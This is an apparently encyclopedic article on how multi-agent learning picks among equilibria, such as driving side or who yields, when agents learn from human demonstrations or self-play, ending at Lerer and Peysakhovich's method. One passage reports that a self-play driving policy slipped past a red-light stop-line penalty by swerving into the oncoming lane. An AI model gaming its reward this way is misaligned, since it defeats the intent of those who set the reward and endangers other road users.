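# Equilibrium selection in learning from human demonstrations: when trained agents adopt a different convention

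## Conventions as one equilibrium among several

Equilibrium selection is the process that determines which of several stable outcomes a group, or a training run, ends in. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many coordination tasks have several solutions that work. For example, traffic keeps left in Britain and right in the United States, and neither country would gain by copying the other. This matters in machine learning when developers train agents, which are programs that act in an environment, to work among people. Recordings of people usually show only one of the possible solutions. An agent may learn that one, or it may settle on another that works well among agents like itself but fails with people.

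### The road-side game

In *Analyzing Games*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2006) describe two drivers heading towards each other in a country without traffic rules. Each must choose to drive on the left or the right without consulting the other. Each driver gets a payoff of 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
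| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. This game has a single situation, so a policy is a probability of keeping right. Suppose the other driver keeps right with probability p. Keeping right then earns p on average, and keeping left earns 1 − p. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most given what the others do. Here, that means keeping right if p is above one half and left if it is below. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. The road-side game has three: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or both toss a fair coin.

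The coin-tossing (mixed) equilibrium earns each driver only one half, and it is unstable. If one driver keeps right even 51% of the time, the other does best to always keep right, and then so does the first. People who meet on foot and keep dodging to the same side, an illustration in LibreTexts' *Examples*, are briefly stuck near this equilibrium. A learner that follows its best responses will leave it after any small deviation and settle on one side, but the payoffs don't determine which.

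Real driving consists of many linked choices, which are usually modeled as a Markov game. The game has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each player, and a rule that gives the next state (or its probabilities) from the present state and everyone's actions. A player's policy specifies how to act in every situation the player may observe, and its value is the expected total of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, require a best response to be best from every possible starting state, including states that ordinary play would never reach. An equilibrium of a driving game therefore specifies which side of the road to drive on, who gives way at a junction, and what to do when somebody fails to give way.

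### Lewis's account

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used the choice of lane as one of eleven examples of a coordination problem. His full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation. R is a convention if the following hold, and if everyone knows that they hold, knows that everyone knows it, and so on:

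1. All members of the population follow R.
2. Each member expects the rest to follow it.
3. Their preferences over the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that all conform to some other regularity R′, provided that at least all but one did, where nobody could follow R and R′ at once.

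Lewis's fourth condition is stronger than Nash equilibrium because it requires not only that no driver wants to change sides, but also that no driver wants anyone else to. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, in the sense that a different convention would have served the same purpose.

A convention can be arbitrary even when one option is better than the others. Lewis argues that keeping right is still a convention in the US, even though the highway patrol fines people for driving on the left, because a driver who expected everyone else to keep left would do so too, despite the fines. Suppose the road-side game gives a bonus b for keeping right, smaller than the payoff of 1 for matching. Keeping right is then the best response whenever the probability p that the other driver keeps right exceeds (1 − b)/2, rather than 1/2 without the bonus. But two drivers who both keep left are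 still in equilibrium, since a driver who switched alone would get b instead of 1. Similarly, a reward term that favours the human convention can make that convention more likely without ruling out the alternative.

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account, with the work that followed it, as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Nearly every part of it has critics. Some of the objections reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matter little here, such as doubts that ordinary people know as much about one another's knowledge as the account requires. Two other objections matter more. Robert Sugden and others deny that a convention must suit everyone in the way the fourth condition describes, because people may respect a rule of property while wishing that others would give up more. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees,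 depending on how likely a solution is to emerge and to last. If training almost never finds an equilibrium, then that equilibrium is weak evidence that the convention could just as well have been otherwise, even if the payoffs are identical.

Lewis was writing about people, who have expectations of each other. A trained policy may have none, so Lerer and Peysakhovich keep only the game-theoretic part of his account and define a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. They call two conventions incompatible if combining them breaks the equilibrium. Formally, two equilibria π and π′, each a full set of policies, are incompatible if (πᵢ, π′₋ᵢ), in which agent i plays its part of π and everyone else plays π′, is not an equilibrium. Keeping left and keeping right are incompatible because a driver who keeps left among drivers who keep right earns 0 and would earn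 1 by switching.

A game can have several equilibria without any risk of miscoordination. Lewis gives payoff tables in which agents who aim at different equilibria always reach some equilibrium, and he does not count these as coordination problems. The definition of incompatibility is binary. A clumsy greeting and a head-on collision both qualify, so the severity of a mismatch has to be measured separately.

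### Cloning, self-play and cross-play

One of the two basic ways to produce a policy for such a game is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning from demonstrations, or recorded situations paired with the actions people took in them. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible under the policy, usually by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a. It uses no reward. A good clone learns the human convention because the convention is in the data, but good clones are hard to train. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that clones play worse than the people they imitate in chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy.

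Self-play needs no recordings. The agent learns from reward, and its partners or opponents are copies of itself or agents learning alongside it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that the partner improves whenever the agent does, which takes a policy from random play to skilled play on simulated experience alone. In the road-side game, self-play ends with both copies on the left or both on the right. Either outcome scores a perfect 1, so the training score doesn't show which convention the run has reached.

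Cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs, reveals it at least in part. If half the runs end on the left and half on the right, two agents from different runs match half the time, so the average payoff is one half in cross-play, compared with 1 in self-play. Lerer and Peysakhovich found such a drop between incompatible partners in a small traffic game. A good cross-play score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because every run might end on the left and match every other run while the human population drives on the right.

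### Why two-player zero-sum games escape

Agents trained by self-play have beaten the best humans at chess and Go without their developers having to consider conventions. Both are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and any two equilibria are compatible.

To prove this, let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff when the first player uses policy x and the second uses y. The second player receives −u(x, y). Take any two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Because x is a best response to y, u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y). Because y′ is a best response to x′, and the second player wants u to be small, u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). The same argument starting from (x′, y′) gives u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y), so all four payoffs must be equal. The crossed pair (x, y′) is then also an equilibrium, because the first player can get no more than this common value against y′, and the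 second player cannot lower it against x.

An agent that learned one equilibrium can therefore face an opponent playing another without doing any worse. An opponent who plays no equilibrium cannot push the agent below the value that all the equilibria share, either. Bakhtin and colleagues write that in a balanced game, the agent will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In a recent example, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by self-play for a one-against-one strategy game, with a reward based only on winning and losing. After seven days on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

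The same proof fails at the second inequality for the road-side game. With x and y as "left" and x′ and y′ as "right", the first chain would read 1 ≥ 0 ≥ 1, because the second driver's best response raises the first driver's payoff, whereas in chess it would lower it. More computing power does not restore the guarantee, because self-play has already solved the game it was set. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case, since agents that invented a way to talk among themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English. Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee. They also note that it has done well at six-player poker, which lies outside the theorem but leaves little room for cooperation.

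### Three reasons for departing from the demonstrations

An agent that drives differently from the recorded humans may be following another convention. It may instead have been trained on a different reward, and so have learned to play a different game, or it may have imitated the humans poorly.

A driving policy trained by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) probably follows a different convention from human drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained the policy by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no human data. They then built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The policy drove both cars, and there were no collisions. Yet in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, even though the stop line means that the car on the side road should yield. Hiding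 the stop lines from the policy changed which car yielded in only one scenario. Either order of passing avoids a crash, so both can be equilibria, and the order the trained cars follow depends on something other than the line. Sisask and colleagues did not check whether either car could gain by deviating, so calling this an equilibrium is an interpretation, though a natural one.

The same policy also exploited a gap in its reward. Training penalised a car for crossing a stop line on red, but on the map each line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and passing beside the line. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected to this behaviour. It doesn't depend on coordination, since the detour would avoid the penalty just as well on an empty road.

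In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a clone of Singapore traffic on 3,200 recorded scenarios, but it was a poor copy. When tested in Singapore, with the clone driving every moving car, it reached its goal only 55% of the time. The recorded human trajectories, converted to the same coarse set of actions, reached it 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the clone's poor performance to the small dataset and to errors that compound as it drives.

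Testing an agent with copies of itself helps distinguish a poor imitation of human behaviour from a different convention. Cornelisse and colleagues compared a policy trained purely by self-play with an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. They tested each with copies of itself and then in human replay, where all other road users follow their recorded paths without reacting. The imitation model collided in 6.1% of runs with copies and 4.4% in replay. The self-play policy showed the opposite pattern, with 1.0% in runs with copies and 2.7% in replay, as one would expect of an agent that coordinates well by rules other than the human ones. Part of that gap may arise because replayed cars cannot brake to avoid a collision. Even a policy that the same researchers had trained to stay closer to human driving, using 30 hours of data, went from 0.0% with copies to 1.4% in replay.

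An agent that scores well with copies of itself may still differ from the demonstrators in either its convention or its reward. To tell which, researchers can surround it with partners who follow the demonstrated convention and react to its actions, then work out its best response under the reward it was trained on. If the demonstrated behaviour is a best response, the human convention was also an equilibrium of the agent's game, and training reached a different one. If the best response is still to slip round the red line, the problem is the reward. In a large game, researchers can only approximate this test by training the agent further with these partners, and if its behaviour doesn't change, training may have failed to find the best response.

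Cornelisse and colleagues attribute unfamiliar conventions to "reward underspecification", and give as examples an agent that reaches its destination in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. People have reasons not to reverse across town even when the streets are empty, and a reward that omits those reasons describes a different game. But agents can learn to drive on the wrong side even when the reward omits none of people's reasons.

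A clone's failures can also have mixed causes. When Wang and colleagues moved their Singapore clone to Boston, it kept driving on the left, as in its demonstrations, and in one scenario it met another car head-on. But the same clone was driving both cars, and two copies that consistently kept left should have passed each other safely. The clone failed 63% of the Boston tests, but only about 11% of runs involved a collision. In most of the other failures, it left the road or ran out of time.

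## What demonstrations of one equilibrium leave undetermined

Even unlimited recordings of drivers who all keep left don't show why they keep left, or what they would do if a car came towards them on the wrong side. Cars trained on recordings from two places with opposite customs can end up following neither.

### Why the drivers keep left

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. A developer can then train a new policy on that reward, even in environments without demonstrations. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) lists this among the method's advantages over copying. With a single agent, it matters little which optimal policy the new training finds, because they all earn the same reward, but the choice of equilibrium can matter a great deal when there are several agents. If the method recovers the payoffs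 of the road-side game exactly, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria of the recovered game. Self-play from an unbiased start will then end on the right, which is the wrong side, in about half of its runs, even though the reward is correct.

Demonstrations don't determine the payoffs exactly. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards are consistent with a single observed equilibrium. Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Seeing both hunt stag tells us only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other keeps hunting stag. A hunter's payoffs when the other hunts hare could be anything. One reward that fits makes stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does, which removes the equilibrium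 in which both hunt hare. Another adds an equilibrium in which one hunts stag and the other hare.

Recordings of keep-left traffic show that keeping left is better than keeping right when the other driver keeps left, but they don't show which is better when the other driver keeps right. A reward of 1 for keeping left, whatever the other driver does, therefore fits the recordings as well as the true reward does. Agents trained on this wrong reward will reliably adopt the human convention, while agents trained on the true reward may not. But if the agents moved to a country where people drive on the right, keeping left would still earn the higher reward under the wrong reward, whereas further training on the true reward would lead them to switch.

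In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) define the solution of a game as its Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. For a single agent, this rule always selects one policy, because any blend of two optimal policies is also optimal and the rule selects the most random blend. A blend of two Nash equilibria is generally not an equilibrium, so Song and colleagues have to assume that the recovered reward has a unique solution. The road-side game does have a unique solution under this rule, but it is the equilibrium in which each driver chooses a side by coin toss.

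Their practical algorithm avoids the difficulty because it never solves the recovered game. It trains the agents to behave so that classifiers can't distinguish them from the experts. A classifier would easily distinguish agents that kept right from experts who kept left, so the agents learn the convention by copying the experts.

Yu and colleagues define a new kind of equilibrium that is unique by construction. The players take turns revising their actions, and each picks an action with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the player's reward given what the others are currently doing and λ measures how rational the player is. Over many revisions, this process converges to a single long-run distribution over combinations of actions. In the road-side game with λ = 1, the value they use, the drivers match 73% of the time, split evenly between left and right. Raising λ makes mismatches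 rarer but keeps the even split, so the unique equilibrium is a mixture of the two conventions. In their experiments, the method recovered rewards that correlated highly with the true ones, and its policies imitated the experts better than earlier methods did. A developer could not tell from either result which convention a fresh training run on the recovered reward would reach.

Freihaut and Ramponi first consider accepting only rewards that support every equilibrium of the original game. That would require knowing all the equilibria, and finding even one is intractable in general. They instead add an entropy bonus, which rewards agents for acting randomly, and describe the resulting equilibrium as unique. The players now make occasional mistakes, which provide information about the payoffs. In their stag hunt, the two hunters choose stag 78% and 89% of the time. These rates rule out the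 degenerate rewards described above but don't identify the true reward.

But in a coordination game, a small bonus leaves several equilibria in place. Let λ now be the weight on the bonus and p the probability that each driver keeps right. Keeping right earns 2p − 1 more than keeping left, so in equilibrium

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/λ)).

If the bonus is large enough that λ is at least 1/2, the only equilibrium is p = 1/2, where each driver is equally likely to choose either side. For any smaller λ there are three equilibria. At λ = 1/4, for example, each driver keeps right with probability 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98, depending on the equilibrium.

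Economists who estimate firms' payoffs from market data face the same problem, and they often assume that a single equilibrium generated the whole dataset. They first estimate each firm's behaviour directly from the data, much as cloning does. Then they look for payoffs that make this behaviour a best response to the rivals' estimated behaviour. Neither step requires solving for an equilibrium, so the method works even if the game has several. Assuming that the data came from one equilibrium is less restrictive than assuming that the game has only one, but it helps only with estimation. To predict what the firms would do after a merger or a new tax, economists have to solve a changed game, and they again need to know which equilibrium the firms would choose.

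### What happens when somebody breaks the rule

Copying actions directly avoids having to infer rewards. But an equilibrium also depends on what people would do in off-path states, the situations that never arise while everyone follows it. Suppose cars on the main road go first at a junction. If main-road drivers keep going whenever a car noses out of the side road, nosing out gains nothing, so nobody tries it and it never appears in the recordings. A clone driving on the main road therefore has no data for this situation. If it happens to brake, a side-road driver who discovers this will nose out every time, so the convention is no longer stable even though the clone has matched every recorded action.

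Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, analyse this problem for a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each agent. The mediator learns its recommendations σ from those of an expert, E. Write Jᵢ(σ) for agent i's expected total reward when everyone obeys σ, and Jᵢ(σ, φ) for its reward when agent i alone deviates according to some rule φ. Three quantities matter:

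- The **value gap** is the largest Jᵢ(E) − Jᵢ(σ) over all agents. It measures how much worse off an agent can be under the learned recommendations if everyone obeys.
- The **regret** of σ is the largest Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ) over all agents and deviations, which is the most that anyone can gain by disobeying.
- The **regret gap** is the regret of σ minus the regret of E.

If the agents choose their actions independently, the regret of their joint policy is also its Nash gap, the most any one agent could gain by changing only its own policy. A Nash equilibrium has a Nash gap of zero.

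Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ) = [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(E, φ)] + [Jᵢ(E, φ) − Jᵢ(E)] + [Jᵢ(E) − Jᵢ(σ)]

The last bracket is the ordinary value gap for agent i, which good copying makes small. The middle bracket is the gain from the deviation under the expert, which the learner cannot influence and which is never positive if the expert is in equilibrium. The first bracket compares the same deviation under the learner and under the expert, so it depends on what the other agents do after someone deviates, and demonstrations of obedient agents may contain no information about that.

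Tang and colleagues show how bad this can get with a game in which two agents share the same reward and can each play a₁, a₂ or a₃. In the opening state, the expert has both play a₁, which leads to a path with no reward. If agent 1 plays a₂ instead, the pair enters a side state that never appears in the demonstrations. The expert would have both play a₃ there, and agent 1 could gain nothing by deviating again, so the expert's regret is zero. The learner has no data on the side state and has both play a₁ there. Agent 1 can then play a₂ again, which takes the pair to a path with a reward of 1 per step. In a game of H steps, the learner's regret is H − 2, although it matches the expert exactly in every state the expert visits. More demonstrations would not help, because they would all show the same path.

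Regret does not always imply harm. In this game the deviation benefits both agents, because the expert's equilibrium was worthless and the learner's ignorance made a better outcome possible. At the junction, the driver who noses out gains and the other loses. In both cases, at least one agent has a reason to abandon the convention in the recordings. This problem does not arise in single-agent imitation, where Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap and the regret gap are equal.

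A regret gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the learner follows the expert's convention, either. Tang and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria that have different payoffs. If the expert plays one and the learner plays the other, neither has any regret, and only the value gap reveals the difference. In the road-side game, the two conventions have the same payoffs, so neither measure can distinguish them.

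| Learned policy | Value gap | Regret gap | Among human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps left and responds to rule-breakers as people do | 0 | 0 | Coordinates |
| Keeps left but responds differently to rule-breakers | 0 | Can grow with the length of the game | Coordinates until somebody breaks the rule |
| Keeps right | 0 | 0 | Collides |

### When copying is enough

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives conditions under which copying produces an equilibrium. If the expert visits every state with positive probability, and the learner exactly reproduces how often the expert takes each action in each state, then the learner's policy equals the expert's and its Nash gap is zero. If the expert leaves some states unvisited, the gap can be of order 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor (the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one). That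 is the worst possible result up to a constant factor, since total rewards are of the same order. Matching only how often the expert visits each state isn't enough, even when the expert visits them all, because different actions can produce the same pattern of visits.

Real clones are never exact, so Bergerault and colleagues look for a bound on the Nash gap that shrinks with the cloning error ε. This error is the average difference between the clone's and the expert's action probabilities in the states the expert visits, measured for the worst-cloned agent. They show that the Nash gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)² for n agents if each expert plays a dominant strategy, a policy that is best whatever the other agents do. An agent facing the clones can then do no better than play its expert policy, so the proof doesn't require finding the most damaging deviation.

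The bound is loose when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With two agents and an error of 0.01, the bound is 4 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible gap is 20. At γ = 0.99, the same error gives a bound of 400, which is twice the largest possible gap.

The assumption of dominance is a more serious limitation. In a strict equilibrium, each agent's policy is the only best response to the others' policies. If a game has two strict equilibria and an agent plays differently in them, that agent has no dominant strategy, because a dominant strategy would have to equal both policies. In the road-side game, for example, neither side is dominant. The guarantee therefore excludes the games where an agent might adopt a different convention from the one in its demonstrations.

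Bergerault and colleagues also prove a more general bound, (2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)², which is more useful for coordination games. Here δ(ε) is the furthest an agent's best response can move from its expert policy when the other agents' policies shift by ε. In the road-side game, keeping left remains the best response despite small cloning errors, so δ(ε) is zero and the bound is as good as it is with dominant strategies. A fairly accurate clone of keep-left drivers is therefore close to an equilibrium.

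Small cloning errors can matter much more in longer games. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which play passes through a long chain of states before reaching the one that decides the payoffs. The expert reaches that state so late that discounting gives it almost no weight in the cloning error ε. A clone that errs only there therefore has a tiny ε, but another player's best response to it can differ from the expert policy in every state. This can happen even though the expert visits every state in the game. Near-collisions at junctions could play the same role in driving, because they are rare in recordings but may decide who gives way.

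### Asking the expert

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, measure how well the recordings cover the states a deviating player might reach. They consider play in which one player switches to a best response against the clone while the other follows the expert. For each state, they divide how often it comes up in this play by how often it comes up in the recordings. The largest ratio gives a coefficient C, and the Nash gap of a clone trained on N recordings is at most proportional to C/√N. If the expert's policies are the only best responses to each other, C approaches a small constant as the data grow, and cloning works well. If a best response leads to a state that the recordings lack, C is infinite.

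In the second case, no other method of learning from fixed recordings is guaranteed to do better. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any such method there is a two-player zero-sum game where the method ends with a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of how actions lead from state to state. This can happen even though any two equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are compatible, because compatibility applies to complete equilibria and a clone has learned only the part of one that appears in the recordings.

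A learner can get around the limit by asking the expert what to do in new states. One of the algorithms that Freihaut and colleagues propose, MURMAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Train an opponent to steer play towards states where the learner's action probabilities differ most from the expert's.
2. Ask the expert what it would do in those states.
3. Move the learner's policy towards the answers.

The guarantee no longer depends on C, but the number of queries grows as 1/g⁸ for a target Nash gap g, so halving the gap takes up to 256 times as many. If the learner has a procedure that computes best responses, the growth falls to 1/g⁴. Cloning scales only as 1/g² where the recordings cover enough, and Freihaut and colleagues found that it could then be more efficient in practice.

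These counts also grow with the number of states, which makes them impractical for large games. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, describe states by a set of features instead of listing them individually. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in these features when the other players follow the expert. The learner can then handle an unrecorded state if its features resemble those of recorded states. Their querying algorithm needs a number of queries that grows as 1/g² and depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

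Viano and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents race to the corner of a 3 × 3 grid. Cloning fitted its training data perfectly, but it approached an equilibrium with only one of three sets of features, the one that came from a neural network. The querying algorithm succeeded with the other two. In Connect4, where the first player can always force a win, they compared a clone with a policy trained by querying a perfect solver. When each policy played first against an opponent trained to exploit it, the clone won no games and the querying policy won 21%. Against the weakest opponent, the clone won 54% and the querying policy won 97%.

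A perfect solver can give an answer for any position, always from the same equilibrium. But a driver who isn't on the road may not know how they would react to a car coming at them on the wrong side, and different drivers may give different answers. Good features cannot replace the expert's answer if the convention changes between places that look alike. A model cloned from Singapore traffic kept left in Boston because it generalised from the recorded roads to similar ones.

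### Recordings that mix two conventions

Freihaut and colleagues mention another remedy, collecting recordings from several equilibria to cover more states, though they consider it rarely realistic. In experiments on a zero-sum game, they varied the share of data from each of two equilibria. Cloning worked when the mixture made C finite and failed otherwise. In a coordination game, however, a clone trained on mixed recordings can perform badly even when recordings from either equilibrium alone would have trained it well.

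Suppose two drivers, A and B, meet at a junction, and exactly one of them yields in every recorded encounter. A yields in half of the recordings and B in the other half, perhaps because the recordings come from two towns with different customs. A developer trains a separate clone of each driver. Each clone learns, correctly, that its driver goes half the time. But the clones choose independently, so both go in 25% of encounters and both wait in another 25%, although neither outcome appears in the recordings.

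If A goes in a fraction q of the recordings and B goes in the rest, the clones fail with probability 2q(1 − q). Even at q = 0.9, they fail 18% of the time. The developer could prevent these failures by having each clone always take its most probable action, so that A always goes and B always waits. With an even split, this rule doesn't determine who goes, because both actions are equally probable for each clone.

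More data of the same kind won't help, because independent clones already fit the recordings as well as they can. With an even split, they assign each recorded encounter a probability of 1/4, while a single model of both drivers could assign it 1/2. The probabilities differ because cloning the drivers separately loses the information that one driver's action gives about the other's.

The Nash gap may not reveal this failure. Suppose each driver gets 1 if exactly one of them goes and 0 otherwise. The two clones are then playing the coin-tossing equilibrium, so the Nash gap is zero, and only the value gap shows that they earn half as much as the people they copied. If a crash is worse than a stand-off, waiting becomes the better response and the Nash gap is positive too. The guarantees of Bergerault and colleagues assume that the experts choose independently of each other in each state, so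 they don't apply to these clones. The economists' assumption of a single equilibrium also excludes this dataset, unless they estimate each town separately.

The recorded drivers follow a correlated equilibrium. Yu and colleagues explain that this is a joint policy in which no agent gains by deviating alone, and that it becomes a Nash equilibrium if the agents' actions in each state are also independent. A traffic light produces a correlated equilibrium when it shows green to one road and red to the other. Tang and colleagues clone the joint action of all agents, which preserves the correlation and is part of why they can call the value gap easy to close. However, their method needs a mediator to draw the joint action and tell each agent its part, and a car that meets a human driver has no such mediator.

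The people in the recordings had no mediator either, so they must have used something they could observe to decide who should go. It may have been the town they were in, who arrived first, or a wave of the hand. If the recordings include that signal, separate clones can use it too, and the problem disappears. Clones that observe each other's movements can also recover during an encounter, since one may brake when it sees the other pull out. But the recordings never show two cars pulling out together, so the clones have no demonstration of what to do next.

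Adding rewards to the recordings doesn't remove the difficulty. Coordination failure is a known problem in offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards without letting the agents try anything out. Suppose that A alone goes in 40% of recorded encounters, B alone goes in 40%, and both go and collide in the remaining 20%. If each agent treats the other as part of the environment, it estimates the value of an action by the average reward that followed it. Drivers who waited always got a reward of 1, while drivers who went got it only two-thirds of the time. Both agents therefore learn to wait, and they wait forever, although the recorded drivers succeeded 80% of the time. Offline agents never experience this stand-off during training, whereas agents training together in a simulator would soon run into it and learn that one of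 them has to move.

Estimating a value for each pair of actions, instead of for each action alone, helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, A waits" both have a value of 1 and the two agents still have to pick the same pair. The developer can ensure this by fixing A's policy first and then training B to respond to it. Whether A goes or waits then depends on how the developer breaks the tie.

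## How training selects an equilibrium, and how a few observations change the result

In self-play, the convention that training reaches depends on the initial policies and how the learning rule changes them, rather than on a developer's choice. A few recorded actions can change which convention that is, even when there are far too few to train an agent by imitation alone.

### Basins of attraction

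Best-response dynamics is the simplest learning rule to analyse. Each player starts with some policy, and the players take turns switching to a best response to the other's current policy. In the road-side game, if the first driver starts by keeping right with probability 0.6, both drivers settle on the right after one update each. If that probability is 0.4, they settle on the left just as quickly.

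An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends in that equilibrium. In the road-side game, the two basins are the same size and meet where drivers choose each side with probability one half. A neural network learning this game starts with random weights and tries random actions, which put it in one basin or the other. The random seed, the number that fixes these weights and actions, therefore determines which convention the network learns.

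Basins can also be very unequal. Take a version of the stag hunt in which the safe option is to forage for plants:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 0, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt, and also for both to forage. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting earns 5q on average and foraging earns 1, so hunting is better only if q is above 1/5. An agent whose initial estimate of q was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would start above that threshold 80% of the time.

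The threshold depends on payoffs that nobody receives in either equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, study a version in which the stag gores anyone who hunts alone. If the payoffs are h for hunting together, g for hunting alone and m for foraging, the threshold is (m − g)/(h − g). Changing g from 0 to −3 in the table above raises the threshold from one fifth to one half, which makes hunting harder to reach even though the payoffs in both equilibria stay the same.

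In a game with many moves, early play can fall far below even a low threshold. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of agents on an 8 × 8 grid with two plants and a stag. An agent earned 1 for stepping on a plant. If both agents stepped on the stag in the same move, each earned 5, but an agent that stepped on it alone earned nothing. Any plant or stag that an agent stepped on then reappeared elsewhere.

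An untrained agent wanders roughly at random, so it is on any given square about 1/64 of the time. When it steps on the stag, its partner steps there in the same move about once in 64 times, so q is about 0.016. Stepping on the stag then earns about 0.08 on average, compared with 1 for stepping on a plant, so both agents learn to walk to the plants. From then on they cross the stag only by accident, so neither has a reason to start hunting. No self-play run reached the hunting equilibrium.

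Peysakhovich and Lerer saw the same thing on a smaller grid when the stag ran away from the agents. They also built a game in which an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. How long plants stayed young affected what agents earned by picking at random, and therefore what they learned, even though it didn't change the payoff of either equilibrium.

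The learning rule also affects which equilibrium agents reach. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two rules in a two-stage stag hunt. Under log-linear learning, where agents choose noisy best responses and the noise gradually disappears, they settle on the safe equilibrium. A rule designed to favour the highest-payoff equilibrium leads them to hunt the stag.

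Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, mapped the basins of a stag hunt for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher reward. Of 441 combinations of starting probabilities, only 27.0% led to joint hunting. The share rose to 42.6% when each agent's updates also took into account its influence on what the partner would learn. The benefit was much less clear with neural networks. In the cooking game Overcooked, one variant of the method had the highest average score, but one run out of 25 produced nearly all of that score.

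Developers can also enlarge the hunting basin by changing the reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin grows as either agent gives more weight to its partner's payoff. But these methods steer agents towards the equilibrium with the highest payoff, which may not be the one people use. They can't help an agent select left or right in the road-side game, where both equilibria have the same payoff. An agent that has learned to hunt will also get a low payoff among people who forage, unless they change their habits. The agent needs observations of people to learn which equilibrium they use.

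### Changing where learning starts

Lerer and Peysakhovich consider an agent that trains in a simulator and then joins a group with an established convention. The agent has a small dataset D of states and the actions that members of the group took in them. Ideally, it would look through all the equilibria of the game and choose the one most likely to have produced the data:

maximise Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎∈Dᵢ log πᵢ(a | s), where every πᵢ must be a best response to π₋ᵢ.

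Here Dᵢ contains the recorded actions of player i. Behavioural cloning maximises the same sum without the constraint, so it has to learn everything from the recordings. The constraint rules out nearly all policies before the agent looks at any data. In the road-side game, only the three equilibria remain, and one recording of a driver keeping right makes the correct one the most likely. In larger games the search is intractable, so Lerer and Peysakhovich use the data to guide ordinary learning instead.

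A developer can make the agents match the recordings throughout training, but this can create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B, and each earns 1 for every other agent that makes the same choice. The stable outcomes are all A and all B. If the recordings come from a group that plays A and the developer forces one agent to match them, the other four can still settle on B, where each earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching. The forced agent earns 0 and would earn 4 by switching to B, so this outcome is stable only while the restriction is in place.

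Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid this by using the data only at the start. They draw a random policy for each player and replace its action in every recorded state with the recorded one. Best-response dynamics then run as usual, and the players can abandon the recorded actions. Since the game and the learning rule are unchanged, if learning converges, it converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

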